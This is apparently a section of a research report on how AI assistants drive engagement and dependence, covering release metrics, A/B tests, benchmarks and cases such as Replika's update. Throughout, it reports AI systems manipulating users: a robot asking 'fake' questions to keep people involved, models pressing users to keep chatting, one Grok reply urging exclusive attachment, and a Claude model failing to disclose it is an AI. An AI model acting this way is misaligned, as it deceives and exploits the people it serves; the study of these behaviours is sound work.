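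Users could also set the level themselves. In *Beyond Failure Recovery*, Fang, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a working controller of this kind for a robot arm that picks up food for people who can't easily feed themselves. They use "engagement" to mean how involved a person is in the robot's decisions rather than how much they use it, but the method could apply to both.

Before the meal, each person uses sliders to choose how involved they want to be, from 0 to 1, and how much work they will tolerate. They can change their chosen level of involvement during the meal. The robot can ask questions, such as where to skewer a piece of fruit. Its software estimates the person's involvement with a formula in which the effect of each question fades over time. It then plans several steps ahead and chooses the questions that keep the estimate closest to the chosen level. The penalty for missing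 that level is the square of the gap, so being 0.2 too high is penalized as much as being 0.2 too low. The software adds a large penalty if the estimated workload exceeds the person's limit.

The team tested the system with 10 people aged 19 to 29, who wore resistance bands to simulate limited mobility. Nine preferred it to a method that considered only workload and success at the task. Everyone found the workload acceptable with both methods, and they were about equally satisfied with how well the robot did its job.

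However, 51.65% of the robot's questions were what the team calls "fake" queries, meaning it asked them only to keep the person involved. For instance, the robot asked about the shape of a piece of food when the answer did not help it pick the food up. The researchers acknowledge that this may raise concerns about deception. The study was also small and included nobody with an actual mobility limitation.

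An assistant that aimed for a level of use chosen by the user would have the same incentive to add unnecessary interaction. If Piotr chose four minutes and got his answer in one, the assistant would have a reason to keep him for another three. A developer can avoid this by treating the chosen level as a ceiling. Piotr might still raise the ceiling on impulse at midnight, so the developer could let him choose in advance to delay any increase until the next morning. Many people will never open the setting, so the developer still has to choose a sensible default.

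The last candidate is to leave engagement out of training altogether, which is roughly what "No other objectives" requires of the model itself. This is simple and removes the most direct pressure on the model to seek engagement. But user ratings can still select for engagement, as the GPT-4o update showed, and so can a release decision that favors the model with more daily users, so the exclusion works only if it covers both. The developer can still watch for sudden drops in use, since an engineer can investigate a drop without rewarding the model for reversing it.

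The last three candidates work better together than any one does alone. The developer leaves engagement out of the reward, chooses the model that benefits users most while staying within a limit on dependence, and lets users set their own ceilings on engagement. A written version for the model might read: "Help people with what they came for. Do not try to increase their visits, messages or minutes. Continue a conversation when doing so gives the person something they would not get from a shorter one and would still be glad of later. Respect any limit they have set."

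### What people would endorse on reflection

The phrase "still be glad of later" in that draft is close to Anthropic's standard of reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. This standard has a clear advantage over counting return visits, because it lets Piotr say he wishes he had gone to bed. But even on reflection, people can endorse reliance that was bad for them or regret reliance that was good for them.

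People may endorse a harmful habit. The widower who talks to an assistant every night might calmly say he is happy, even if he has stopped answering his daughter's calls. He can't easily compare these evenings with the ones he would otherwise have had. If the assistant has agreed with him for a year, it may also have shaped his opinion. People may also endorse a habit because they lack information. Ana might endorse handing over the accounts until an auditor asks her a question she can't answer.

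People may also disapprove of their own harmless habits out of guilt. Someone raised to think idle talk wastes time may regret a pleasant, harmless half hour of it. A programmer may feel she ought to write every line herself, although her work has improved since she stopped. In Milton and colleagues' survey, the typical young adult who felt dependent on chatbots did not report losing sleep or failing to cut down. A developer that treated every such feeling as evidence of harm would discourage a lot of useful activity. Alarming news stories could also make people feel guiltier even if their behavior hasn't changed.

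Kleinberg and colleagues avoid this difficulty by assuming that a person's actual preferences are the ones they hold on reflection. This is reasonable for someone deciding whether to keep eating chips, but less convincing when the reflective preferences come from anxiety or from ambitions the person never lives up to. Joan may think, on reflection, that she should spend her evenings learning Portuguese, and still be content that she doesn't.

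Anthropic's wording adds another complication, because what a person "would" endorse is hypothetical, and in a conversation the model has to guess it. OpenAI points out that an assistant can rely only on what it can observe in the current interaction and rarely knows the user's full situation. Claude may infer from a student's messages that she wants to learn calculus and not just hand in the homework. It has much less evidence of what a stranger would endorse when he asks for a third bedtime story in a week.

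Asking people directly is better than guessing if they know how much they have used the assistant and the question comes at a calm moment, from a source other than the chatbot they may be attached to. A general question about whether they use AI too much will mostly measure guilt, so the question should be about a real choice, such as whether they would rather have spent yesterday's half hour with the assistant on something else.

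Even good answers shouldn't become the whole objective. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking people how much unwanted time they spend on a platform, but they warn against simply minimizing it, since a person who never visits spends no unwanted time there. Endorsement seems most useful as strong evidence, though other evidence can outweigh it. If the widower approves of his evenings but sees his family less and sleeps badly, the developer shouldn't count those evenings as a success just because he approves.

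### The paternalism objection

The widower could reply to that last judgment that his evenings are none of the developer's business. Adults are allowed to watch television for six hours or spend every weekend fishing. A company that decides which hours are good for them replaces their idea of a good life with its own, while knowing very little about their lives. It may also do the most damage to people with the fewest alternatives, if it takes away companionship they can't replace.

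Both companies accept much of this. Askell and colleagues want Claude to treat people as intelligent adults who can determine what is good for them, and they describe paternalism and moralizing as disrespectful. OpenAI prefers to make as many of its rules as possible easy to override, partly to avoid being paternalistic. It does have the model assume, unless evidence suggests otherwise, that people have a weak preference for things such as truth, kindness and self-actualization, but this assumption must never override what OpenAI, the app's developer or the user has asked for.

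One answer to the objection is that a developer can't avoid influencing how much people use its product, because it has to decide whether answers end with an offer of more help and how warmly the assistant says goodbye. If the developer doesn't train its model to increase use, the widower can still talk all night if he wants to. The objection is therefore a weak argument against leaving engagement out of the reward.

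Another answer is that people often want help with their own impulses. The guest hopes the host will move the chips, but he isn't asking the host to choose his diet. If Piotr sets a limit of four minutes and the assistant reminds him of it, the assistant is following his instructions. This answer works best when the person has expressed the wish. A developer that infers the wish from usage data would often guess wrong, because signs of dependence are rare and detectors produce many false alarms.

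The objection is strongest against caps and refusals that apply to everyone. In the example, Joan would lose 6.4 points under a four-minute cap, and Piotr would gain nothing that he couldn't get by setting his own limit. Piotr might never set one, in which case the cap would help him. But the developer would be making Joan's evenings worse to help Piotr, without asking her.

Protective rules can also make a model less caring. Askell and colleagues give the example of training Claude always to recommend professional help when someone discusses emotional topics, even in unusual cases where this isn't in the person's interest. They worry that this could teach Claude that it cares more about protecting itself from blame than about the person it is talking to. They offer no experiment to support this example.

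The case for protection is much stronger for children, since adults routinely limit how children spend their time. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) added separate principles for users aged 13 to 17. Anthropic requires users of its Claude app to be over 18, but Askell and colleagues acknowledge that minors may use it anyway and tell Claude not to guess someone's age from inconclusive signs. When the signs are unclear, an assistant will protect some teenagers too little if its objective was written for adults, or treat some adults like children if it was written for teenagers.

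## Choosing metrics and a release rule

An objective starts to shape a product when a team has to meet it before releasing a new version. The team then needs measures of benefit and guardrail metrics, which must not worsen if the change is to go ahead. Conversation length is a poor choice for either. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), a study of people who reported psychological harm, found that conversations continued more than twice as long on average after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest. A team that rewarded length would favor those conversations too.

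### Six measures of benefit and harm

The measures below are closer to what a developer should want, but a team could still improve each one without helping anyone, sometimes unintentionally.

| Measure | What it captures | How to collect it | How a team could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task completion | Whether people got what they came for | Ask a random sample, check results such as working code, or have a second model read the conversation | Split one job into several easy ones, or use a lenient judge |
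| Delayed rating | Whether people think the time was well spent | Ask a random sample a day or a week later | Ask only after pleasant sessions, or word the question so that nearly everyone agrees |
| Change in well-being or skill | Whether people are better off or more capable | Repeat a short questionnaire, or a task done without the assistant | Leave out people who quit |
| Contact with other people | Whether the assistant replaces human company | Ask how many meals or conversations people shared last week | Have the model keep telling people to call a friend, which may change their answers more than their lives |
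| Failed attempts to cut down | Loss of control over use | Ask whether people tried to use it less and what happened | Hide the settings for limits, so that fewer people try |
| Results for the heaviest 1% | Harm concentrated in a few people | Report the other five measures separately for this group | Redefine the group after seeing the results |

Task completion is a suitable metric for Ana's invoices, but the widower who wants company in the evening has no task to complete. For him the delayed rating matters more, and its wording can determine the result. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop with staff from seven large online platforms. Several participants said that people rarely answer anything but 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, and that "worth your time" is too low a bar to separate fairly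 good from very good. One YouTube survey therefore offered mostly superlatives, up to "absolutely outstanding".

Broad questions about well-being seldom detect an effect. In the platforms' experiments, changes to ranking typically moved such measures by less than 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. One platform advised keeping the scope narrow, because it could reduce unwanted contact from strangers for teenagers but could hardly raise their general well-being. For an assistant, a narrow question might be whether Piotr got to bed when he meant to, or whether Ana can explain last month's accounts without the assistant.

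Human contact needs its own question because people can enjoy an assistant even as it takes the place of friends. Zhang and colleagues found that heavier chatbot use was linked to less time with others, and the link held when they excluded the 108 participants who had since stopped using chatbots. The link is still a correlation, so a developer should compare users' human contact across randomly assigned versions of the assistant, not between heavy and light users.

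Data on usage settings can't replace asking users about failed attempts to cut down, because people rarely change their settings. In an internal Meta document cited by Cunningham and colleagues, 0.72% of people hid "like" counts when hiding them was optional, but 35% left them hidden when that was the default. Similarly, few people may set a time limit even if many would accept one.

### Why averages hide harm to a few

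Suppose a new version lowers well-being by one standard deviation among the heaviest 1% of users and changes nothing for the other 99%. The average across all users falls by 0.01 standard deviations. To detect a change that small with 80% power, a developer would need about 157,000 survey answers from users of each version. If it surveyed only the heaviest 1%, it would need about 16 from each.

The required sample sizes differ so much because they grow with the inverse square of the effect, and averaging has made the effect a hundred times smaller. A real effect would be less neatly confined to one group of users, but Cunningham and colleagues make the same point about ranking, where an average change of 1% may be a 10% change for a tenth of users. They describe a YouTube project that aimed to reduce "unhealthy" recommendations for the 5% of users who saw the most of them, rather than for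 the average user.

The team has to choose the heaviest 1% of users based on their use before the test. If it uses data from the test itself, the two groups are no longer comparable, because a more absorbing version pulls new people into the top 1%. Some of them may be healthier than the people they displace, which could make the new version look safer. Since heavy use isn't a problem in itself, the team should compare heavy users of the new version with heavy users of the old one.

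### What other signals cost social media companies

Social media companies have tried for years to rank posts by more than predicted clicks and viewing time, and their experiments give the best evidence of how much usage they lose by doing so. In 2020, Facebook and Instagram gave some users a mostly chronological feed instead of one ranked by predicted engagement. Over three months, those users spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram.

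Adding other signals to the ranking reduced engagement much less. YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, and watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks. By three months, watch time had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group. Facebook did the reverse, removing some quality signals for a random group of users. After a month these users were slightly more active, viewing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else.

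In both cases, a test of two or three weeks would have favored the product that was worse even by the company's own commercial standard. Product teams usually decide on launches after one or two weeks.

Five of the seven platforms at the workshop also used surveys about individual posts or videos. Because few people answer, a platform trains a model to predict what everyone else would have said and uses the predictions to rank content. One platform put the typical correlation between predicted and actual answers at 0.2, so the predictions account for about 4% of the variation in answers. Weak predictions can still help when a platform makes billions of decisions. When Facebook used predicted answers to a "worth your time" question to rank political posts, views of misinformation fell by 12% in a 15-day test.

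Several platforms told the workshop that ranking by survey answers can help keep users, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this. Much of the other evidence comes from company statements and leaked documents, and companies are more likely to talk about changes that benefited them. For an assistant, some protective changes may lower use permanently, for example if lonely people start calling their friends instead. A developer that accepts only changes that eventually benefit its business would reject these.

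### Testing a model before release

Tests can find bad behavior before a model is released. In a typical multi-turn test, one language model plays a user, the model under test replies, and a third model judges the transcript. Anthropic runs these tests for sycophancy over dozens of exchanges, and people spot-check the third model's judgments.

Testing only single replies can overstate how well an assistant performs. In Anthropic's late-2025 tests on suicide and self-harm, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of clearly risky single messages but in 86% of longer conversations. The two sets of scenarios differ, so conversation length may not explain the whole gap.

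In a harder test, Anthropic had new models continue real conversations that older versions of Claude had begun, as if the new models had written the earlier replies, and checked whether they changed course where the older model might have been sycophantic. Opus 4.5 did so 10% of the time and the smaller Haiku 4.5 37% of the time. Anthropic hadn't selected conversations that had gone wrong, so some may have needed no correction. It attributes Haiku's better score to training that emphasized pushback, which users sometimes found excessive. A team that maximized this score alone could therefore end up with an argumentative assistant.

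For engagement, a developer should at least test how the model responds to goodbyes. The simulated user says it has to leave, and the judge marks any reply that asks a new question, hints at something unsaid or expresses hurt. Some goodbyes should come late in the conversation, since in the Flourish records that De Freitas and colleagues analyzed, the odds of a goodbye rose by about half with every ten extra messages. The test should also include users who need more than a farewell, such as one who has just mentioned chest pain, so that the model doesn't learn to let every user go immediately.

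People should also try the model. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would sometimes add an opt-in "alpha" phase, in which interested users give feedback before release. These volunteers are probably more enthusiastic than most users, so their approval is weaker evidence than their complaints.

### What current benchmarks measure

Several public benchmarks test for behavior that prolongs use or deepens attachment. *DarkBench* (2025) tests for dark patterns, which are designs that steer people towards what suits the company. *INTIMA* (2025) sorts replies by whether they encourage companionship or maintain boundaries, and has a category for keeping users talking after their question has been answered. HumaneBench, from the group Building Humane Technology, covers eight principles, including respect for users' attention, according to Built In.

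Three newer benchmarks appeared in 2026. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) starts from messages that real people sent to ChatGPT. *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) simulates four users who grow steadily more attached, including a recently widowed retiree. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) combines criteria from 26 sources.

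| Benchmark | Method | Result | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DarkBench* | 14 models, up to GPT-4o | Dark patterns in 48% of cases; attempts to retain users in up to 97% for one model | Old models and invented prompts |
| *INTIMA* | 368 single messages | Replies that encourage companionship predominate | No later turns |
| HumaneBench | 15 models, 800 scenarios | 10 models turned harmful when told to ignore humane principles | Invented scenarios |
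| *EUDAIMONIA* | 26 models, 969 opening messages, 3,147 checks | Violations from 13.8% (Grok-4.7) to 67.3% (Grok-3) | Verdicts change with small changes in wording |
| *CoMPASS* | 8 models, conversations of up to 12 turns | 6 models encouraged more attachment when the user pressed for it in every way at once | The two judges often disagree |
| *ImpactBench* | 10 models, 48,540 conversations of up to 6 turns | Desired behavior in 68.7% of tests, harmful behavior avoided in 53.1% | Simulated users push for failures |

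The HumaneBench result matters most for companies that build on someone else's model, since they can write such instructions themselves. But ForkLog reports that even without instructions to do so, models nudged people to keep chatting after hours-long exchanges.

Training can change these scores quickly. In *EUDAIMONIA*, Grok-3 had the highest violation rate and Grok-4.7, released 19 months later, had the lowest. GPT-6 Astra had the second lowest, at 19.2%, and Claude Opus 5.5 had 28.6%. Huang and colleagues published their opening messages in May 2026, before the three newer models came out, so a company could have trained its model on those messages. To check, the team tested models on 229 longer conversations it had kept private. Grok-4.7 and GPT-6 Astra again had the lowest rates, at 20.1% and 24.0%, so the improvement wasn't limited to the public messages.

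A model can have fewer violations in total while one kind becomes more common. Claude Opus 5.5 had fewer violations overall than earlier Opus models, but its rate of failing to say it was an AI when users seemed to take it for a person was 16.3 percentage points higher than Opus 4.7's. A release rule should therefore use the kinds of violation that matter for engagement, not the total.

The item on engagement hooks, tactics that extend a conversation beyond what the user asked for, is one of the least reliable when a model does the judging. Pairs of human annotators agreed on 95% of the examples. Claude Opus 4.6, the main judge, agreed with them on 82.5%, and GPT-5.4 on only 57.5%. Slightly rewording users' messages changed the verdict on engagement hooks in 14 of 36 comparisons. This is a small sample, but it suggests that a three-point gain on one set of prompts would be weak evidence that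 an assistant had improved.

*CoMPASS* had a related problem. Its judges scored each reply from 0 (maintains boundaries) to 3 (actively encourages attachment). Claude Sonnet 4 gave 52.4% of replies a 0, while GPT-5.2 gave only 8.9% a 0 and usually chose 1. They ranked the eight models in almost the same order but disagreed on 10 of 24 planned comparisons between conversations with and without a user who grew more attached. Some replies, though, clearly encouraged attachment. One version of Grok told a user, "Yes, come to me first—I'm always here, 24/7, no appointments."

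A developer should run the old and new versions on the same prompts, word each prompt several ways, use at least two judges, and have people read the cases where the judges disagree. Even then, the result describes only what the model does. Huang and colleagues say explicitly that they measure possible precursors of harm, not harm itself. Measuring harm would require following users over time.

### An A/B test that should block a release

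Suppose a new version passes these tests and goes to 110,000 randomly chosen users, while another 110,000 keep the old one. The numbers are invented, and each user contributes one task.

| Measure | Old version | New version | Change, with 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who return the next day | 50% | 51% | +1 point (0.6 to 1.4) |
| Tasks completed | 70% | 70% | 0 points (−0.4 to 0.4) |
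| Users with signs of dependence | 0.15% (165 people) | 0.20% (220 people) | +0.05 points (0.015 to 0.085) |

Daily return has risen by 2% in relative terms, and a team that looked only at the first two rows would release the new version. For every million users, the new version brings back 10,000 more people the next day, and 500 more show signs of dependence. Users didn't complete more tasks, so these results are not evidence that the extra visits helped them.

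The test needed this many users because dependence is rare. For 80% power at the 5% significance level, the number in each group is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ is 0.0015 and *p*₂ is 0.0020. The first factor is about 7.85, the sum in brackets is about 0.0035 and the squared difference is 0.00000025, which gives about 110,000 users per group. Detecting the rise in daily return requires only about 39,000 per group. A test of that size would have less than a 40% chance of detecting the rise in dependence, so a team that planned its test around return rates would usually report a gain and no significant harm.

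A rule that blocks releases only after a significant increase in harm would therefore reward small tests. The developer should have to show instead that any increase is tolerably small:

The new version should be released only if it meets four conditions. First, in private test conversations, it does not pressure users to stay or encourage exclusive attachment more often than the old version. Second, the 95% confidence interval for the change in task completion lies entirely above −0.5 points. Third, the 95% confidence interval for the change in the share of users with signs of dependence lies entirely below +0.03 points. Fourth, delayed ratings, sleep and human contact are no worse among the 1% of people who used the assistant most before the test. A higher return rate does not count in favor of release.

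The new version fails the third condition because its interval reaches 0.085 points, above the limit of 0.03 points, or 300 people per million. That limit is a judgment about how much harm is acceptable. The fourth condition needs a minimum number of answers, or a team could pass it by surveying too few people.

Such a rule requires a large test. With 110,000 users per group, a version that had no effect on dependence would pass the third condition less than half the time, because its interval would extend to about 0.032 on average. The developer needs about 260,000 users per group to give that version an 80% chance of passing. Large companies can easily run a test of this size, but a small one might have to accept a looser limit and rely more on reading conversations.

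The calculation also assumes that the developer can identify dependence without error. With the hypothetical detector described earlier, which correctly flags 90% of reliant users but also flags 1% of everyone else, the share of flagged users would rise only from 1.13% to 1.18%. Detecting that increase would take about 900,000 users per group. The new version might also cause more false flags among its own users, so reviewers should read a sample of flagged conversations from both groups without knowing which version produced them.

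The team doesn't have to abandon an update that fails the test. If the new version also gives better medical answers, the team can look for whatever raised dependence, perhaps ending replies with a question, then remove it and test again.

### Checking after release

Ten releases that each added just under 0.03 percentage points could all pass, and together they would raise the rate of dependence from 0.15% to nearly 0.45%. To detect this cumulative increase, the developer can keep a small random group of users on an earlier version and compare them with everyone else. Social media platforms typically keep such groups for 6 to 12 months. The rule can then limit the total increase over a year as well as the increase from each release.

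Such groups are harder to keep for an assistant than for a news feed. An old model may lack safety fixes, and its users would notice that it is worse at their work. A developer could give the group security and accuracy updates but hold back changes to personality, memory and notifications. This would test only the parts of the product most likely to affect attachment.

Surveys sent one and six months later should go to everyone in a random sample, including people who have stopped using the assistant, as Marek stopped using his breathing app.

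Voluntary deactivation experiments can show what an assistant has replaced. Zhao and colleagues grouped people by how heavily and how long they had used ChatGPT, randomized within those groups, and recorded when each person first broke the agreement to stop using it. A developer could use this design and also compare versions of its assistant. If users of the new version ended the pause sooner, or found it more distressing, that would be stronger evidence of dependence than frequent return visits. The most dependent users may refuse to take part, so the developer should also compare refusals between versions.

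Voluntary use after a trial is harder to interpret. After Guingrich and Graziano's three-week trial, 22% of the chatbot group who answered a follow-up survey had kept using the chatbot, while 62% of the comparison group had kept playing their word games. The researchers concluded that the chatbot was no more habit-forming than the games. This is reassuring about that chatbot for an average participant, but people also go back to things simply because they like them.

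### Privacy, missing answers and outside audits

The most informative data set would link a person's conversations to their sleep, loneliness and friendships, and few people would want an AI company to have it. A developer can avoid much of the risk by asking for consent, keeping survey answers away from the advertising and growth teams, deleting the link to accounts after the analysis and publishing only group totals. It should ask people about their social lives rather than infer them from contacts or location. Secretly monitoring lonely people to find out whether they are being exploited would be hard to defend, so these limits are worth keeping even though they make the data worse, because people who consent will differ from those who don't.

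Missing answers can be a bigger problem than small samples. If 10% of people reply to a survey and 70% of them say their time was well spent, the share among everyone surveyed could be anywhere from 7% to 97%. The true figure is unlikely to be at either extreme, but a bigger survey with the same response rate would leave the range unchanged. Randomly assigning users to two versions of the assistant helps only if the same kinds of people reply in both groups. A developer can pay a small random sample of the people who didn't reply to answer the survey, then compare their answers with those of the original respondents. The payment should be generous enough that most of them answer. If far more people fail to answer in one group than in the other, the team should treat the result as unresolved and not as a pass.

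The company that profits from a release shouldn't be the only one to check the figures. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues point out that regulators often rely on assessments that AI companies produce themselves, and they publish their own criteria and transcripts so that others can dispute them. Outside experts who reviewed a sample of their automated verdicts agreed with 83.3%. Independence is a matter of degree here as well. *ImpactBench* and *EUDAIMONIA* share two researchers, and in *CoMPASS* the same Claude model played the user and served as the main judge, while the two Claude models under test got the best scores. (GPT-5.2 produced nearly the same ranking, which makes favoritism a less likely explanation.)

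Outside researchers can run benchmarks on any public model, but they can't see a company's A/B tests, comparison groups or rejected versions. An auditor therefore needs confidential access to those records, and should be someone the product team can't choose or dismiss. The developer should file the release rule with the auditor before each test starts, including the limit on dependence and the definition of the heaviest users. Otherwise the team could raise the limit after seeing the result.

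## Responding when a person's use looks harmful

A release rule protects users as a group, but a developer also has to decide what to do when one person's use looks harmful. The developer will usually be unsure whether it is, since most flags for emotional reliance are false alarms. It makes sense to start with steps that do almost no harm to someone flagged by mistake, and to require better evidence for each stronger step.

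### Plain endings and break reminders

The mildest step is to let a conversation end. In the farewell experiment with companion chatbots, people who got an ordinary goodbye sent almost no further messages. A developer can remove attempts to prolong the conversation for all users, so it doesn't need to identify those whose use looks harmful. Users may lose an occasional useful offer of more information, but the assistant can usually include that information in its answer.

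The next step is a break reminder, which OpenAI added to ChatGPT on August 4, 2025. OpenAI uses a pop-up to tell users in long sessions that they have been chatting a while and to ask whether this is a good time for a break. The buttons are labeled "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". OpenAI did not disclose how long a session must last to trigger the reminder or give data on whether people stop. In December 2024, Character.AI had announced a similar notice for hour-long sessions.

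Trials in other products suggest that reminders work only if they are hard to ignore. *Good Vibrations* (Okeke, Sobolev, Dell and Estrin, 2018) tested an app that limited daily Facebook use. Once people passed the limit, their phones vibrated every few seconds until they left Facebook. In a three-week experiment with 50 people, use fell by more than 20% but rose again when the vibrations ended. TikTok's prompt for teenagers, which appears after an hour and asks for a passcode, had much less effect. Average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107, according to internal documents that NPR reported on in 2024.

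Users can dismiss ChatGPT's pop-up reminder with one click, much like TikTok's prompt. A reminder that is harder to dismiss would probably shorten more sessions, but it would also interrupt a programmer in the middle of fixing a bug, and someone who has just described a panic attack could take it as a rejection.

### Limits that users set

There is better evidence for limits that people set for themselves. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song gave a random group of American smartphone users a tool for setting daily limits on their apps. Over 12 weeks, the group spent about 22 minutes (16%) less a day on social media, browsers and video than people without the tool. Changes to a limit took effect only the next day, so nobody could raise one on impulse.

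These participants had joined a study about phone use, and many other people would never open such a setting unprompted. A developer could offer it at a useful moment, such as when a user mentions being tired after another late night. A limit on an assistant also needs exceptions that a limit on Facebook doesn't. Piotr, who wants to be asleep by eleven, should still get an answer at two in the morning if his child has a fever.

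### Encouraging other support

OpenAI has addressed emotional reliance mainly by changing what the model says. In October 2025 it updated GPT-5 to encourage contact with other people when someone seems exclusively attached to ChatGPT. In OpenAI's sample conversation, a user says they like talking to AIs more than to real people. The model thanks them, says it is there to add to what people give them, not replace it, and asks what makes these conversations feel easier. The question might help someone notice what they find lacking in conversations with people. It also keeps the conversation going, so a strict judge of engagement hooks might mark it down.

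OpenAI measured the change in three ways.

| Measure | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate from recent ChatGPT traffic | GPT-5 of August 2025 | About 80% fewer replies that fell short of OpenAI's guidelines |
| Automated scoring of more than 1,000 difficult conversations | GPT-5 of August 2025 | 97% of replies met the guidelines, up from 50% |
| Clinicians' ratings (507 replies) | GPT-4o | 42% fewer undesired replies |

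OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* gives unrounded scores of 0.507 and 0.976, so the failure rate on the automated test fell by 95%. The clinicians saw a smaller improvement, but they compared the new model with a different older one. Across this and the other mental health topics, clinicians agreed on only 71–77% of replies. A score of 97% therefore shows that the model follows OpenAI's definition of a good reply, which experts partly disagree on.

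All three results describe replies, and none shows whether users called a friend afterwards or relied on ChatGPT less. Human contact may well help those who seek it, as it did the students who texted a fellow student. But suggesting that someone see people is a much weaker intervention than giving them a partner who texts back. Someone with no one to call could feel turned away if they heard that suggestion every night.

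OpenAI has made emotional reliance part of its standard safety tests for new models, which should make it harder for a later update to undo the change unnoticed. Long conversations are a weak point, and *Helping people when they need it most* listed them among the areas where OpenAI still had to strengthen its safeguards. OpenAI later introduced safety summaries, which help ChatGPT recognize risks that become clear only over time, but at first limited them to self-harm and harm to others. Dependence also shows up over weeks rather than in one message, so extending the summaries to cover it would be a natural next step.

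Anthropic's measures concentrate on crises. A small model scans conversations on Claude.ai for signs of suicide or self-harm and triggers a banner with helplines, drawn from a network that covers more than 170 countries. In one test, new models continued real conversations about mental health struggles or self-harm that older models had begun. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, compared with 36% for Opus 4.1. Anthropic's account of these safeguards includes no break reminders, time limits, or equivalent of OpenAI's measure of emotional reliance.

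### Less warmth or less access

A developer can also make the assistant more reserved. In Kirk's trial, people given reserved chatbots became less attached than people given warm ones, but were no healthier emotionally or socially. The trial gave each person one personality from the start, so it didn't test making a familiar chatbot more reserved, where the person would lose the warmth they were used to.

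Some users will try to undo a reduction in an assistant's relationship-seeking behavior. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026), which draws on 13 interviews, 43 survey responses and more than 41,000 Reddit posts and comments, found that people with ChatGPT companions used steering strategies, such as written instructions about how ChatGPT should behave, to preserve the relationship after model updates. The safest time to reduce relationship-seeking behavior is therefore before attachment forms, in the assistant's default behavior for new users.

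Restricting access is the strongest response, and companies have mostly used it for minors. Anthropic disables accounts that it confirms belong to people under 18. Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s by November 25. It first limited these chats to two hours a day and said it would lower the limit over the following weeks, one of the few attempts to withdraw access gradually.

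For adults, the best evidence in favor of stopping is the fourteen-day deactivation experiment, which found a small fall in loneliness. But the participants had volunteered, mostly used AI for work, and knew they would get it back. The result is therefore weak evidence of what would happen to someone who can't calm down without a chatbot and loses it without warning.

### What a developer can borrow from therapy

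A therapist who worries about a client has three tools that a pop-up lacks. The first is a regular check on the outcome, such as the progress reviews that Robinson and colleagues recommend. The second is a goal agreed with the client, against which those checks can measure progress. The third is a planned ending. In many courses of therapy, the client knows roughly when the sessions will stop and uses the last few to review what has helped and plan what to do if the problem returns.

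A person can end one kind of use without closing their account. Someone may want to stop talking to an assistant in bed but keep using it for recipes. Agreeing on an end date may even speed up progress, as the eight-session limit seemed to do in Barkham's trial.

A developer could offer an optional weekly check-in to a widower who talks to an assistant every night and has stopped answering his daughter's calls. If he accepts, he answers questions about his sleep and his meals with other people, and the advertising and growth teams can't see his answers.

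| Week | Evenings with the assistant | Nights of bad sleep | Meals with others | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 5 | 0 | The assistant asks how his week has been and offers the check-in |
| 2 | 7 | 5 | 0 | He chooses two goals, Sunday lunch with his daughter and bed by eleven, and sets a reminder for 10:30 |
| 4 | 7 | 5 | 1 | The reminder hasn't helped, so he moves the chats to before dinner and looks for a bereavement group |
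| 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 | No change |
| 8 | 4 | 2 | 3 | He keeps the new routine and chooses a check in a month |

In week 1, the developer has only a flag that is probably wrong, so it avoids doing anything that would bother the man if he were fine. By week 2, he has said that he sleeps badly and sees nobody, which is much better evidence. The week 4 review matters most because he has been dismissing the reminder every night, and a developer that counted reminders shown would have recorded seven successes a week. If he had mentioned suicide at any point, the assistant should have skipped these steps and directed him to crisis help at once.

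The plan's success should be judged by whether he eats with other people, not by the drop from seven evenings to four. If he had cut down to two evenings but still eaten every meal alone, the developer should have treated the plan as a failure and helped him change it.

Many people would improve without the plan, because grief often eases with time and people tend to attract attention when they are at their worst. Better sleep therefore doesn't prove that the plan worked. To test it, the developer could offer the plan immediately to a random half of the people who qualify and to the rest eight weeks later. If 50% of the first group and 45% of the second were sleeping better by week 8, the offer would have led to better sleep for about 5 more people in 100.

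### When a companion changes overnight

The clearest evidence on sudden loss comes from Replika, which removed erotic role-play from its app worldwide without warning in February 2023, after an order from Italy's data protection authority. Chatbots that had flirted with users the day before began replying, "let's change the subject."

*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 12,793 Reddit posts from that January and February. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141, while positive ones rose from 24 to 60. The change was far larger than at the same time in 2022 or around another Replika update, which ties the reaction to this update. People who are upset have more reason to post, so the figures don't measure how the average user felt.

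In a separate survey, 120 Replika users rated on a 100-point scale how much they would mourn a permanent loss. The ratings were 64 for their Replika, 55 for a favorite game character and 75 for a pet. The survey went out through Replika's official channels, which attract devoted users.

The company backed down in March and let people who had joined before February 1 return to their old version. In a follow-up experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found that an option to revert reduced the sense of loss but did not remove it.

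Something similar happened with a general assistant in August 2025, when OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and cut most users off from GPT-4o. Thousands protested under the hashtag #Keep4o. OpenAI restored the old model and later set its final shutdown for February 13, 2026, according to The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"*. The article describes an analysis of 1,482 of the posts, in which people wrote about the model much as they would about a friend who had died.

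De Freitas's team has since compared the two updates using 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each. Boles (2026) reports in *Chatbot attachment issues* that the share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT. Among posts that expressed this kind of loss, about 20% on Replika and 15% on ChatGPT also mentioned mental health, with words such as "depressed" or "can't cope". The team counted words and did not assess anyone clinically.

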